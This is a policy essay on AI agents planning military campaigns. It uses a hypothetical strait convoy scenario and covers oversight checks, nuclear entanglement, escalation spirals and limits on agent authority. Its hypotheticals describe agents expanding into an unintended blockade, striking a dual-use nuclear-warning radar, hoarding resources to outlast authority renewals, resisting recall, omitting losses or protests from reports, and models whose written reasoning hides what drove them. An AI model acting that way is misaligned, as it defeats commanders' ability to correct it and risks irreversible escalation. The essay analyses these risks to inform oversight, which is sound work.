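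Written reasoning can also be an unreliable account of what caused an action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that reading a model's reasoning had become less dependable with GPT-6 Astra. An armed force that changed models every few weeks would therefore have to retest this safeguard after each change.

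If an agent writes in its reasoning that it will leave a loss out of its daily report, the commander has good reason to stop it. Reasoning that shows no sign of trouble is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe. It would be especially weak in the case of the blockade, because the agent never decided to start it.

### How commanders trust their subordinates

Proponents can fairly reply that commanders have never checked subordinates' plans line by line. A commander who puts a captain in charge of the convoys doesn't recalculate how much fuel they need, and mission command couldn't work if every commander did. Commanders trust subordinates because they share the same training, answer for what they do and have produced good results. If that is enough for a captain, it seems unfair to demand a complete audit of an agent's plan.

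A language model shares part of a human staff's training, because it has read a great deal of military doctrine and can apply it. But when an officer writes a thorough supply plan, the commander can usually assume that the officer also understands what would happen if the fuel ran out. With a model, the quality of one piece of work is weaker evidence of its other abilities, as the uneven scores in MA-Bench showed.

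An agent can't be held accountable the way a human planner can, because it has no career or freedom to lose. The commander and the developer can still answer for what the agent does, which gives them a reason to be careful but doesn't restrain it during the campaign.

Of the ways to assess a human commander, judging by results carries over best to agents. In one respect an agent is easier to assess than a person, because testers can put it through the same crisis a thousand times. But to show with 95% confidence that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one campaign in a hundred, they would need about 300 campaigns in a row without a disaster. Only simulation could provide that many, and its results depend on how well the simulator represents the enemy.

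No general has a record of 300 campaigns, so commanders must trust generals largely for other reasons. Commanders know their generals personally, can question them and can often predict how they will behave under strain. They can question an agent too. US officers already use a "backbrief", in which subordinates explain to the commander how they intend to carry out their mission. The strait commander could ask the agent whether it would attack a headquarters outside the capital, and what would make it do so. A bad answer on day one would be useful to know about, even though the answers might not predict the agent's behaviour on day 25.

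Trusting a human commander too much has also ended badly. In September 1950, during the Korean War, Douglas MacArthur's landing at Inchon succeeded despite his superiors' doubts. In October he lifted a restriction on sending American troops close to the Chinese border. The Joint Chiefs of Staff questioned the order but let it stand, and China's main offensive in late November drove his forces back down the peninsula. The Joint Chiefs had held back partly because his success at Inchon made them reluctant to challenge him, much as accurate software makes people less likely to catch its errors.

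The comparison with subordinates shows that it is unreasonable to require a complete audit, but it doesn't justify giving an agent as much freedom as a captain. Some of the reasons for trusting a captain don't apply to an agent, and the staff would need other checks to make up for that.

### Checks that don't require reading everything

The commander's explicit limits are the easiest thing to check. Software can compare every order with the list of permitted forces and forbidden targets, and unlike an officer, it doesn't get tired. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) proposes that human control should vary with the situation, with people approving decisions that commit the force and supervising more loosely where speed matters. This would make good use of people's limited attention, but someone would have to recognise in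 advance which decisions commit the force, and the order that moved the patrols towards the enemy's harbours looked like a routine change.

Outcomes are easier to check than decisions. The commander would not detect the blockade from the count of 40 ships a day, so he or she would have to track measures that the objective leaves out, such as missile stocks, how far patrols are from the enemy's coast and how many boats they turn back. The staff should compare these figures with those from day one as well as the day before. If they did this every seven days, they would find on day 28 that patrols had moved to the enemy's harbours and had been turning boats back for two days.

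Working out which decision caused a bad outcome is harder. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people command a carrier group in a naval computer game. The players divided aircraft between attack and defence once a minute for up to seven minutes, with advice from two AI systems. When results came late, they often blamed the wrong adviser or changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. The players were civilians and the games were short, but a commander in the strait would face the same problem with a delay of weeks.

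To check the plan's assumptions, the staff could ask the agent to list everything that must stay true for the plan to work, along with a sign that each item has failed. The list will omit any assumption the agent hasn't identified, so a few officers should write their own from the original orders before they read the agent's. Their situation would then be closer to that of the West Point cadets, who had formed a view before they received advice. Writing this second list would also take hours rather than the weeks needed for an audit.

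A simulator that the agent didn't use to make its plan offers a more independent test. In the IFPV study, a plan that read well led to severe losses when it was run in a simulator. If two simulators would each miss a particular flaw one time in five, and their errors are independent, both will miss it only one time in 25. But if both are built on the assumption that the enemy never fires near the larger power's warships, the second will catch almost nothing that the first missed.

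Rival plans can show the commander where a choice is necessary, as Denzel's team found. The staff could have a different model, or a few officers, plan from the same orders without seeing the agent's version. If the agent's plan puts patrols outside the enemy's harbours and the rival plan keeps them beside the convoys, the commander can answer one clear question instead of reading 2,000 decisions. Agreement between the plans would be weaker evidence, because models trained on similar material may leave out the same things.

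An ordinary rival plan is also useful when the agent's plan is too strange for officers to understand. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the more creative an AI strategy is, the harder it is for people to understand. Officers who can't follow the agent's reasoning can still compare the two plans, see what additional risks the agent's plan takes, and ask whether the expected gain justifies them.

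Writing the rival plan would also give officers practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people who only watch a machine lose the skills they need when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents, although the evidence on long-term use is still limited. But a planning team needs a week or more for mission analysis alone, so if the strait agent replans every day, its staff could write rivals to only a few of the 40 plans.

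## How could a campaign run by an AI agent end in catastrophe?

A campaign run by an AI agent could lead to a nuclear exchange, which nobody can undo, or to a war that spreads to other countries, which is very hard to stop. Both are harder to reverse than an unwanted blockade, which a commander can lift after noticing it. But either outcome would happen only through a series of events, and people could intervene to prevent it at most steps.

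### Attacks on systems that serve two purposes

Nuclear powers use some of the same radars, satellites and communication networks for conventional and nuclear operations, a practice known as entanglement. In *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous* (2019), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and conventional missiles. In a conventional war, Russia might attack them to get more of its conventional missiles past American defences. The United States would then be less able to see a nuclear attack coming, and might conclude that Russia was preparing one.

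In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), Acton calls this an incidental attack because the attacker wants only to win the conventional war and damages the nuclear system as a side effect. He writes that China, Russia and the United States are all developing conventional war plans that include attacks on command systems. An agent that learned from military doctrine would probably treat such attacks as normal.

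*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes several fears that an incidental attack could cause. China or Russia might think the United States was about to destroy its nuclear weapons. If the United States were attacked, it might think a nuclear strike was imminent. Or it might not expect a strike yet, but worry that without the damaged system it couldn't limit the harm from a later one. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) explains that efforts to limit the harm would almost certainly fail anyway, but leaders might not know this and might act to keep the option of trying.

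Suppose the larger power in the strait has built a radar on the enemy's coast. The enemy's boats use it to find merchant ships, but it is also secretly part of the larger power's nuclear missile warning system. On day 22 the strait agent works out that the boats depend on the radar and orders a strike on it. The radar is not in the capital or a civilian port, so the strike breaks none of the commander's limits.

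| Link in the chain | What must be true | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| The coalition destroys the radar | The orders don't rule it out, and the agent needs no approval | The commander, the staff or the crew told to fire |
| The strike weakens the larger power's nuclear warning | The radar has both uses, and the agent doesn't know or doesn't care | An intelligence officer who knows what the radar does |
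| The larger power suspects a coming nuclear attack | It sees no more likely explanation | Diplomats, or a coalition leader who calls to explain |
| It puts nuclear forces on alert, and the coalition takes this as preparation to attack | Each side assumes the worst about the other | Political and military leaders on both sides |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | A leader thinks it is the least bad option, or a unit on alert makes a terrible mistake | The leader, and the officers who handle the weapons |

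The strike also changes how the larger power interprets later warnings. Suppose a signal is 100 times more likely during a real nuclear attack than at other times. In peacetime, an officer might put the chance of an attack at one in a million, and the signal would raise that estimate to only about one in 10,000. But if the officer already put the chance at one in 100 because somebody had just destroyed a warning radar, the same signal would raise it to about 50%.

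People have a good record of dismissing false alarms in peacetime. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites 1,152 moderately serious ones from early-warning systems, nearly three a week. Somebody had to assess and rule out each one, which is harder to do when an enemy is bombing the radars.

An agent could start the same chain of events without ordering a strike. Acton and colleagues warn that a country might find spying software in its command network and mistake it for a weapon meant to disable the network. An agent with broad authority to gather intelligence could plant such software there as part of its ordinary work.

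### Would a leader really launch?

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing*, argue that the last link is extremely unlikely to follow from the others. A leader who fears losing nuclear weapons can negotiate, retaliate with conventional forces, send submarines to sea or hide mobile missiles instead of launching them. Launching first at an enemy that can strike back would invite the attack the leader feared.

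A state may also have too little time to launch its nuclear weapons. A bomber detected 100 kilometres away and flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour arrives in six minutes. Kroenig and Massa doubt that a state could identify it, reach its leaders, decide and fire before then. Software could do this faster, but they wrote that no nuclear-armed state had a plan to automate launch. They also wrote that China's leaders keep tight control of warheads because they don't trust lower commanders with the decision. An agent running a conventional campaign wouldn't control any nuclear weapons.

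Past crises give the sceptics some support. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones apparently damaged a radar at Armavir that was part of Russia's nuclear warning system. Acton told Angry Planet's *Nuclear Warning Signs in Russia's War on Ukraine* that the strike was a bad idea but would probably not cause further escalation, and no nuclear exchange followed. Indian and Pakistani leaders have repeatedly contained crises since 1999, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026). During their conflict in May 2025, India struck an air base close to the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear forces, according to The Citizen's *The Nuclear Edge*. But Washington reportedly stepped in because it feared nuclear escalation, according to South Asian Voices, so restraint by the two sides may not fully explain the outcome.

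Experts disagree about the risk that a conventional war between the United States and China would turn nuclear. Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear*, argues that Chinese leaders could reasonably mistake an American conventional campaign for an attempt to disarm them, and might see limited nuclear use as their least bad response. Wu (2021), in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, considers the risk of unintended escalation "extremely low", but says both sides must take precautions and show restraint to keep it low. An AI agent that attacked any target its orders didn't forbid would undermine that restraint.

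Kroenig and Massa mainly dispute that a leader would launch nuclear weapons deliberately. They accept that a state might put its nuclear forces on alert or let lower commanders order a launch, and that this could plausibly raise the risk of an accident. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes a case at Malmstrom Air Force Base in which US forces put missiles on alert so hurriedly that a single crew could physically launch them without authority.

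Even if humans control the last link, the decision to use nuclear weapons, an agent can raise the overall risk by making the earlier links more likely. As an invented example, suppose the five links in the table have chances of 30%, 50%, 20%, 20% and 5%, each given the ones before it. Multiplied together, they give a 0.03% chance of nuclear use. If an agent is more likely to strike the radar, the first chance might rise to 90%. If it also keeps attacking while diplomats are trying to explain, the third and fourth might rise to 40%. The total would then be 0.36%, twelve times as high, even though the leaders are no more willing to launch than before. That is still a small chance, but few governments would knowingly accept a twelvefold increase in the risk of nuclear war.

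Experts estimate that one military decision could roughly triple the risk of a nuclear war. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) reports their forecast of a 1.3% chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030. The chance rises to 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region, and falls to 1.1% if it doesn't. The forecast isn't about AI agents, and forecasters have no past nuclear exchanges to check their estimates against.

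### A war with nobody able to end it

A campaign can also become catastrophic without nuclear weapons if the fighting doesn't stop. Fred Iklé, an American strategist and later a senior Pentagon official, studied this problem in his 1971 book *Every War Must End*. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Every War Must End* (2013), his main conclusion was that leaders who go to war need both a military and a diplomatic strategy for ending it.

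The Jewish Policy Center recounts his example of Pearl Harbor. Japanese planners carefully counted ships, fuel and men before the attack, but had only a vague idea of how the war would end. They thought it almost impossible that the United States would surrender, and hoped to influence events somehow. Similarly, the strait agent's orders specify 40 ships a day until day 40, but not the terms on which the coalition would accept peace.

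The agent could make peace harder by disabling the enemy's command. Suppose it destroys the main headquarters and communication links on day 20, and the enemy's government decides to accept a ceasefire on day 29. If no successor has both the authority to order the boat crews to stop and a way to reach them, some crews will keep attacking. The agent, which has to protect the merchant ships, may treat these attacks as a breach of the ceasefire and strike back. The enemy government then has to justify the ceasefire to its own people.

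Several people could interrupt this sequence. Enemy captains might stop fighting on their own initiative, mediators could carry messages, and the coalition commander could order the agent to hold fire while the news spread. When Japan surrendered in August 1945, the emperor sent members of his family to distant commands to confirm the order in person. That worked because the emperor was alive and his officers still obeyed him.

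Leaders also disagree with one another about peace. Every country has its hawks and doves, according to the Kirkus review of Iklé's book. A strike on the leadership may kill those who would have argued for a settlement, but it may equally kill those who were blocking one. This is why researchers have found it hard to say whether removing leaders ("decapitation") shortens wars.

Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work* (2012) is the best-known evidence that killing or capturing insurgent leaders can work. He examined 118 attempts, 46 of which succeeded. When an attempt succeeded, the campaign was more likely to end quickly and the government was more likely to win. Price found that killing or capturing leaders does less to destroy older terrorist groups, and may have no effect on groups that are old enough. Peace Science Digest attributes the mixed results partly to different ideas of success,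 since a war can stop and then start again.

The strait agent, however, faces a state, and states have more ways to replace a leader than most insurgent groups do. PoliSciData summarises research by Flores on wars between states, which found that a change of leader is more likely to end a war in an autocracy than in a democracy. This is evidence against assuming that losing a leader prolongs a war. But Flores studied leadership changes in general, and a new leader who takes over in an orderly way can negotiate more easily than one hiding from air strikes.

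In the war with Iran, a recent case, American and Israeli attacks killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, 28 February 2026. A provisional council took over to continue the war, according to DW's *Iran after Khamenei* (2026), and Khamenei's son Mojtaba later succeeded him. Ynetnews' *Khamenei killing shatters Iran's order, triggers high-stakes succession race* named the security chief, Ali Larijani, as one of the pragmatic figures who might bridge the transition. By late March, Israel had killed Larijani too, according to 1News (2026).

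In July, officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the younger Khamenei was probably still making the main decisions from hiding, but mostly through intermediaries, which made everything cumbersome. He was also believed to have ruled out serious talks on the nuclear programme until a durable ceasefire took effect. So Iran still had someone who could negotiate, but the attacks apparently made communication slower. We can't tell from one war whether it would have ended sooner if the leader Iran had at the start had lived.

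### Two agents facing each other

The enemy in the strait might also have an agent. On day 12 the coalition's agent refuels its aircraft and moves its mine-clearing ships out of range, in case the enemy attacks. A force preparing to attack would do the same things. The enemy's agent sees this and moves its missile launchers from their depots, where they would be easy to destroy, into firing positions. The coalition's agent then sees the launchers there. Each precaution makes an attack seem more likely to the other side, which may eventually judge it likely enough to strike first.

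Whether this spiral grows or fades depends on how strongly each agent reacts. Suppose the agents take turns adjusting how many missile batteries they have ready to fire, and each aims for 10% more than it sees on the other side. Each response multiplies the number by 1.1, so after 24 responses it is almost ten times as high (1.1^24 ≈ 9.8). If each agent aims for 10% fewer than the other side, 24 responses reduce the number to about 8% of what it was (0.9^24 ≈ 0.08). The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races in a similar way.

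Agents that respond faster than human staffs could escalate or calm a crisis sooner. Two human staffs that each responded once a day would take 24 days to make 24 moves each, while two agents that responded every hour would take one day. The agents could calm a crisis this fast if both were willing to settle for less than equality. That seems optimistic, because no model made a concession in Payne's simulated crises.

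Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and author of books on military AI, compares this danger to a stock-market crash. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to a large sale and to one another drove American share prices down within minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the losses at about $1 trillion, although prices mostly recovered the same afternoon. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre asks whether military systems could cause a "flash war" that escalates too fast for people to control. Regulators have installed circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too quickly, but a 2018 article republished by CNAS, Scharre's think tank, points out that battlefields have none.

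Military forces move more slowly than the comparison suggests. A program can sell a million shares in a fraction of a second, but a warship travelling at 20 knots needs more than five hours to cover 200 kilometres. Crews have to load weapons and refuel aircraft, and many warships must return to port to replace their missiles. Numbers are limited too. In the calculation above, the agents could order ten times as many batteries to get ready within a day, but the enemy might not own that many. The physical delays give people time to notice and call the other side. They give much less protection once missiles are loaded and in range, or in cyber operations, where the agents could do a lot of damage before anyone intervened.

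In other ways, war is more dangerous than a market. An exchange can immediately halt all trading, but no neutral authority can make two hostile armies stop fighting. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, whereas a strike that has killed 200 sailors can't be undone. The sailors' government may feel it has to respond even if both sides know a software error caused the strike. A war between agents would therefore probably develop over hours or days, with pauses, but its effects would be much harder to reverse.

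### Would people stop it, or do the same themselves?

Orders have to pass through people who may object. In June 1999, after the war in Kosovo, Russian troops reached Pristina airport before NATO's forces. NATO's supreme commander, Wesley Clark, wanted the runways blocked to keep out Russian reinforcements. The British general there, Mike Jackson, refused because he didn't want to start a world war, and the two men's governments settled the dispute. A captain in the strait might similarly refuse to fire on the larger power's warships.

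Jackson could see that the order he was given was dangerous. The captains in the strait would find it harder to tell that a series of patrol orders amounted to a blockade, or that a coastal radar was also part of a nuclear warning system. Uncrewed ships and aircraft have no captain to object. Refusals therefore protect well against openly reckless orders to human crews, but poorly against most of the mistakes in these chains of events.

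Sceptics can also point out that people have caused every war so far. Reiter (2010) discusses several leaders who fought on when victory was unlikely, including Japanese leaders who refused for years to negotiate although many of them knew the war was lost. An agent that sometimes caused disasters would still be an improvement if it caused fewer than the people it replaced, but nobody has measured whether it would.

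German naval planners in the First World War made a mistake that a badly instructed agent might make. They calculated that if submarines sank 600,000 tons of shipping a month, Britain would have to give up within five months. Germany removed the restrictions on its submarines in February 1917, and in April they sank far more than the target. But the United States entered the war that month, and Britain didn't give up. The planners had known that the United States might enter, but had judged that the war would be over before American troops mattered.

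*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) answers the sceptics by arguing that human limits used to restrain escalation and that AI systems remove those limits. This argument is only partly convincing, since the limits didn't stop the German admirals. A more specific worry is that an armed force could use the same model in all its campaigns, whereas a bad general usually runs only one. If the model underestimates the danger of attacking command systems, it may make that mistake in every crisis at once.

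### Obedient agents and misaligned ones

None of these chains requires an agent that wants to harm its own side or to start a larger war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) likewise says that military escalation in general could come from the interaction of automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information.

The agent that destroys the radar may be trying to do exactly what its orders ask. It could do so simply because its objective leaves out the larger power's fears, or because it doesn't know what the radar is for, in which case even a perfect objective wouldn't help. If a commander asks for safe shipping and doesn't mention how the war should end, an obedient agent could also disable the enemy's command and leave nobody able to arrange a ceasefire. Two obedient agents could start fighting because each expects the other to attack, even if both governments want peace.

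By the broad definition of alignment, an agent that does these things is already misaligned, since its behaviour doesn't match what its commander intended. But whether the agent stops when the commander notices the problem is important in practice. If the commander calls on day 22 to cancel the strike on the radar, an obedient agent cancels it. An agent that resists correction might carry out the strike before the order takes effect, or leave the larger power's protest out of its daily report.

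These chains therefore require a misaligned agent only when the agent itself defeats the people trying to stop it, for example by continuing the campaign after its commander has told it to respect a ceasefire. In the other versions, the people who could have stopped it don't understand what is happening, or understand too late. Teaching an agent to obey would keep it from defying its commander, but would leave most of the danger that people won't understand what is happening in time.

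## Would narrower tools or limits on authority remove the danger?

The coalition in the strait could try to reduce these dangers by giving its planners a set of narrow tools instead of a general agent. Alternatively, it could keep the general agent but restrict what the agent may do, for how long and by what means.

### A staff with narrow tools

Suppose the staff has three programs. A logistics tool works out how to deliver fuel, missiles and spare parts. A routing tool schedules convoys and the search patterns of the mine-clearing ships. A simulator plays out a course of action against a modelled enemy. None of them has the objective of getting 40 ships a day through the strait. Officers ask one tool a question, look at the answer, and decide whether to base the next question on it.

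Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the general case for such designs in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observed that AI developers mostly build systems to do a particular task with limited time and resources, and he called these systems services. A translation program finishes its text and does nothing to influence the reader. Drexler argued that a growing collection of services could eventually do any job people wanted, especially once some of them helped to develop new ones. The collection would be as capable as a general agent, but no single service would need to pursue a goal in the world for months. To make a large plan, people could have some systems propose options and others criticise them, then make the choice themselves. Drexler accepted that someone could build a general agent, but thought people could get most of the benefits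 without one.

Many unsanctioned subgoals help only over time, and a service doesn't run long enough for them to help. In the earlier calculation, a three-day build-up increased the number of ships escorted only if the agent controlled more than 15 days of the campaign. Acquiring a bigger depot or avoiding a recall would not help a tool that returns a fuel schedule in four minutes and then stops.

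| Risk | What happens to it with narrow tools |
|---|---|
| Resisting a recall, or taking other commands' assets | Almost disappears from the software, though officers may still do it |
| Striking first, or disabling enemy command | Moves to people |
| Plans too large to audit | Lessens, but errors can hide between the tools |
| Emergent strategy | Lessens, and partly moves to people |
| Escalation | Lessens, because more people and more hours stand between a warning and an order |

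Giving a decision to people doesn't guarantee a better one. On day 12, when the intelligence report gives a 20% chance of an enemy attack, an officer might ask the simulator to compare waiting with striking first. If the simulator scores each option by the number of ships that get through, it will rank striking above waiting, just as the agent did. The officer has the advantage of being able to ask what the score leaves out, but may not think to. The German admirals' forecast about sinking British shipping was just as narrow, and the Kaiser approved their plan.

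A narrow tool is easier to check than a campaign plan because its task has a clear definition of success. Engineers can run the routing tool on ten thousand old problems and count the failures. The mistakes they miss often arise when one tool's output is passed to another. In 1999, NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one program gave thruster data in pound-force seconds and another read it as newton-seconds. In the strait, the logistics tool might count a tanker in harbour as available while the routing tool treats every available tanker as already at sea. The officers who carry figures from one tool to the other would have to catch the mismatch.

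With narrow tools, the blockade would also be less likely to arise unnoticed. An officer would have to write the day 26 order for patrols to turn boats back, and would be more likely to recognize it as a blockade than an officer approving it among 2,000 other decisions. But a staff under pressure could still arrive at a blockade one order at a time, much as American officials gradually escalated the war in Vietnam.

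### Narrow systems can surprise people too

A narrow system can still find a strategy that nobody intended. AlphaStar could only play StarCraft II, yet it surprised professional players. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. Its boat kept catching fire and never finished the race, but the program outscored human players.

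Making a tool narrow limits the damage it can do. A routing tool, for example, can only produce bad routes. But the harm also depends on what people connect the tool to. The Patriot system is built only for air defence, yet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A commander who worries only about general agents could overlook the danger of a narrow program that controls missiles.

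Narrow tools can also start to behave like a general agent when people link them. Suppose an officer writes a script to avoid copying figures between programs by hand. The routing tool now sends its schedule to the logistics tool, which checks the fuel and passes the plan to the simulator. The simulator scores the plan by ships delivered, and the script makes small changes and reruns the process until the score stops rising. The officer then sets the script to repeat this every hour with the latest reports. The combined system now pursues a goal, plans, tests and adjusts to results, although no part of it does so alone. If the officer also connects it to the system that sends out orders, the coalition will have put an agent in command without anyone deciding to build one.

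US policy would make such a script easier to write. In its January strategy, the Department of War requires AI systems to have modular interfaces, so that other companies can replace or connect a component without the original contractor's help. This suits Drexler's design, since a force can swap a faulty tool without touching the rest. But it also means that a rule requiring a person to start each step may be all that keeps the tools separate. A commander can check whether they still are by asking what would happen if everyone left the room. The tools are separate only if the work would stop.

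### Would the slower side lose?

The most common objection to narrow tools is that people slow them down. In his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents will beat tools in competition because they don't have to wait for a person to read each answer. He added that an agent can become more capable than a tool, since it can choose what to look at next and how long to think. If he is right, an armed force that used only tools would have slower and less capable systems.

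The delay matters more when the enemy changes tactics often. If the enemy changes tactics every *D* hours and a force needs *R* hours to replan, the force follows an outdated plan for *R*/*D* of the time. For example, a staff with narrow tools might need six hours to replan, while a general agent might need ten minutes.

| How often the enemy changes tactics | Time on an outdated plan, staff with tools | Time on an outdated plan, general agent |
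|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 4% | 0.1% |
| Once a day | 25% | 0.7% |
| Twice a day | 50% | 1.4% |

The agent does far better in the table partly because the table assumes that ships can carry out a new plan at once. If ships need five hours to get into position, however fast the planner is, the figures for an enemy that changes tactics daily become 46% for the staff and 22% for the agent. The agent's advantage shrinks from about 36 to 1 to about 2 to 1, which could still decide a campaign. The larger ratio is closer to the truth in cyber operations, where no ships have to move into position.

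Narrow tools can also be fast. The best tool in the Air Force's experiment, which only produced options, did so in under a minute. A staff could save more time by agreeing beforehand what to do if, for example, the ally closes its air base. The hard cases are the ones nobody foresaw, and in those a commander would most want a person to think before the force acts.

None of this will reassure a commander who expects the enemy to use a general agent. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The military's revised doctrine on choosing targets, which it approved in April but did not publish, follows the same reasoning. Bloomberg saw the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting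 Military Targets* carries its report. According to the doctrine, systems in which a person starts each action will give way to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The document also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

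The objection is probably right that a force that fears losing will hand over more decisions to AI agents. It is a weaker argument for doing so in the strait, because the coalition could recover from a six-hour delay in replanning but not from destroying a nuclear power's warning radar.

### Limits on a general agent

A commander who still wants the general agent can restrict it. Each restriction addresses some of the risks, but a long campaign makes every restriction harder to maintain.

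The strait agent's authority could expire every five days, so that it stops unless the commander renews it. This would give people regular chances to notice an emergent strategy. It could also weaken the agent's incentive to build up resources, but only if the agent expects a substantial chance that its authority won't be renewed. Suppose the agent counts only the ships that pass while it is in charge. If it expects a 50% chance of each renewal, it can expect to run for about ten of the 30 days of traffic, which is too short for a three-day build-up to be worthwhile. If it expects a 90% chance of each renewal, it can expect to run for about 23 days, and the build-up is worthwhile again.

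In war there is rarely a convenient day to let an agent's authority expire. If it runs out on day 20, when a convoy is halfway through a channel and nobody else knows the plan as well as the agent, the commander would probably renew it. American presidents have found ways round a similar limit. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, they must end military action after 60 days, or 90 if the troops need time to withdraw, unless Congress approves it. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air operations in Libya beyond the deadline, arguing that they didn't amount to "hostilities".

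Requiring approval at each phase would let the commander judge the whole plan before the force commits to it, which helps when nobody can audit the plan step by step. But this can miss changes made within a phase. If the strait campaign has one phase for opening the channel and another for keeping it open, all five changes that led to the blockade fall inside the second, and the commander never has to approve them. It would work better to review the plan on fixed dates and compare it each time with the original.

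Approvals also take time, and commanders under pressure start to see the delay as a danger. In September, Hegseth ordered officials to weigh the risk of delaying counter-drone weapons alongside the risk of using them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, which makes refusing more work than agreeing. The order speeds up the supply of equipment without changing the rules for using it, and it is a sensible response to drones that are killing soldiers now. But if a headquarters treated its agent's requests the same way, requiring approval for each phase of a campaign would soon do little to limit the agent.

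Lists of forbidden or permitted targets are the most direct protection against unsanctioned subgoals and some kinds of escalation. The strait commander wrote a list of forbidden targets, so the agent could treat everything else as allowed, including the coastal radar and the headquarters outside the capital. A list of permitted targets would have ruled out both, even though nobody had thought of them. However, an agent limited to a permitted list will run out of permitted options more often, and in *Instrumental Choices*, agents took the most forbidden shortcuts when they had no permitted option left. A commander who uses a permitted list therefore needs software that enforces it, and should tell the agent that reporting failure is acceptable.

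Lists of permitted targets and means tend to grow during a campaign. During the bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, officials in Washington approved targets and drew restricted zones around Hanoi and Haiphong. Commanders complained that they were losing the war because of the limits, and Washington gradually approved more targets. Even a fixed list would not have prevented the blockade, because any list of permitted means would include patrols and convoy bookings.

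The commander could also let the agent plan but not issue orders. A person could then stop a bad decision before it took effect, which helps against every risk in the table above, but only if that person has time to think. If the agent produces 2,000 decisions a day and an officer takes just 30 seconds to forward each one, forwarding alone takes almost 17 hours. Someone will then suggest sending them all at once, which would in effect let the agent issue the orders.

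The commander's power to dismiss the agent at any time is the last protection if the others fail, and it matters most for ending a war. This power gets harder to use the longer the agent is in charge. If the commander dismisses the agent on day 25 and no officer has kept their own plan, the staff may not finish a new mission analysis before day 32. It would help if the staff practised the handover by running the campaign without the agent for one day in every ten. The commander would then find out early if they could no longer do it.

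In June, Donald Trump called for military AI systems to be controllable in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which defines this as people being able to monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". He also ordered agencies to make sure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A commander would not want a supplier to switch off the strait agent in the middle of a convoy, but the order leaves the decision to stop entirely with the people under the most pressure to continue.

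A general agent under all these limits would closely resemble one of Drexler's services. It would work only briefly on a question, propose only means on a set list, and leave people to give the orders. The force would give up much of the speed that made the agent attractive.

### The American rules on autonomous weapons

International rules could ease the competitive pressure, because a force loses less by slowing down if its rivals have to slow down too. But the rules in place in December 2026 are mostly about weapons, and an agent that plans a campaign may not count as a weapon.

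The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012. It defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, writes that the 2023 version left the core unchanged. Designers must make sure that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force, a phrase quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

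Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version of the directive, told reporters that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system and did not cover science and technology work, Breaking Defense reported.

The 2023 text mostly doesn't cover planning software. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems, as well as cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles, so it wouldn't apply to a strait agent that only drafted or recommended plans. It probably wouldn't apply to one that sent orders to a ship's captain either, since the crew would still aim and fire. If the agent chose targets for armed drones that attacked without a person's approval, the agent and the drones together could meet the definition.

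Some experts want to close this gap. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that software count as a weapon system in its own right if it merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would keep the existing definitions but update them. Under the CSIS proposal, the strike on the coastal radar would clearly fall within the directive. The convoy bookings and patrol routes that produced the blockade still wouldn't, because none of them involved a strike.

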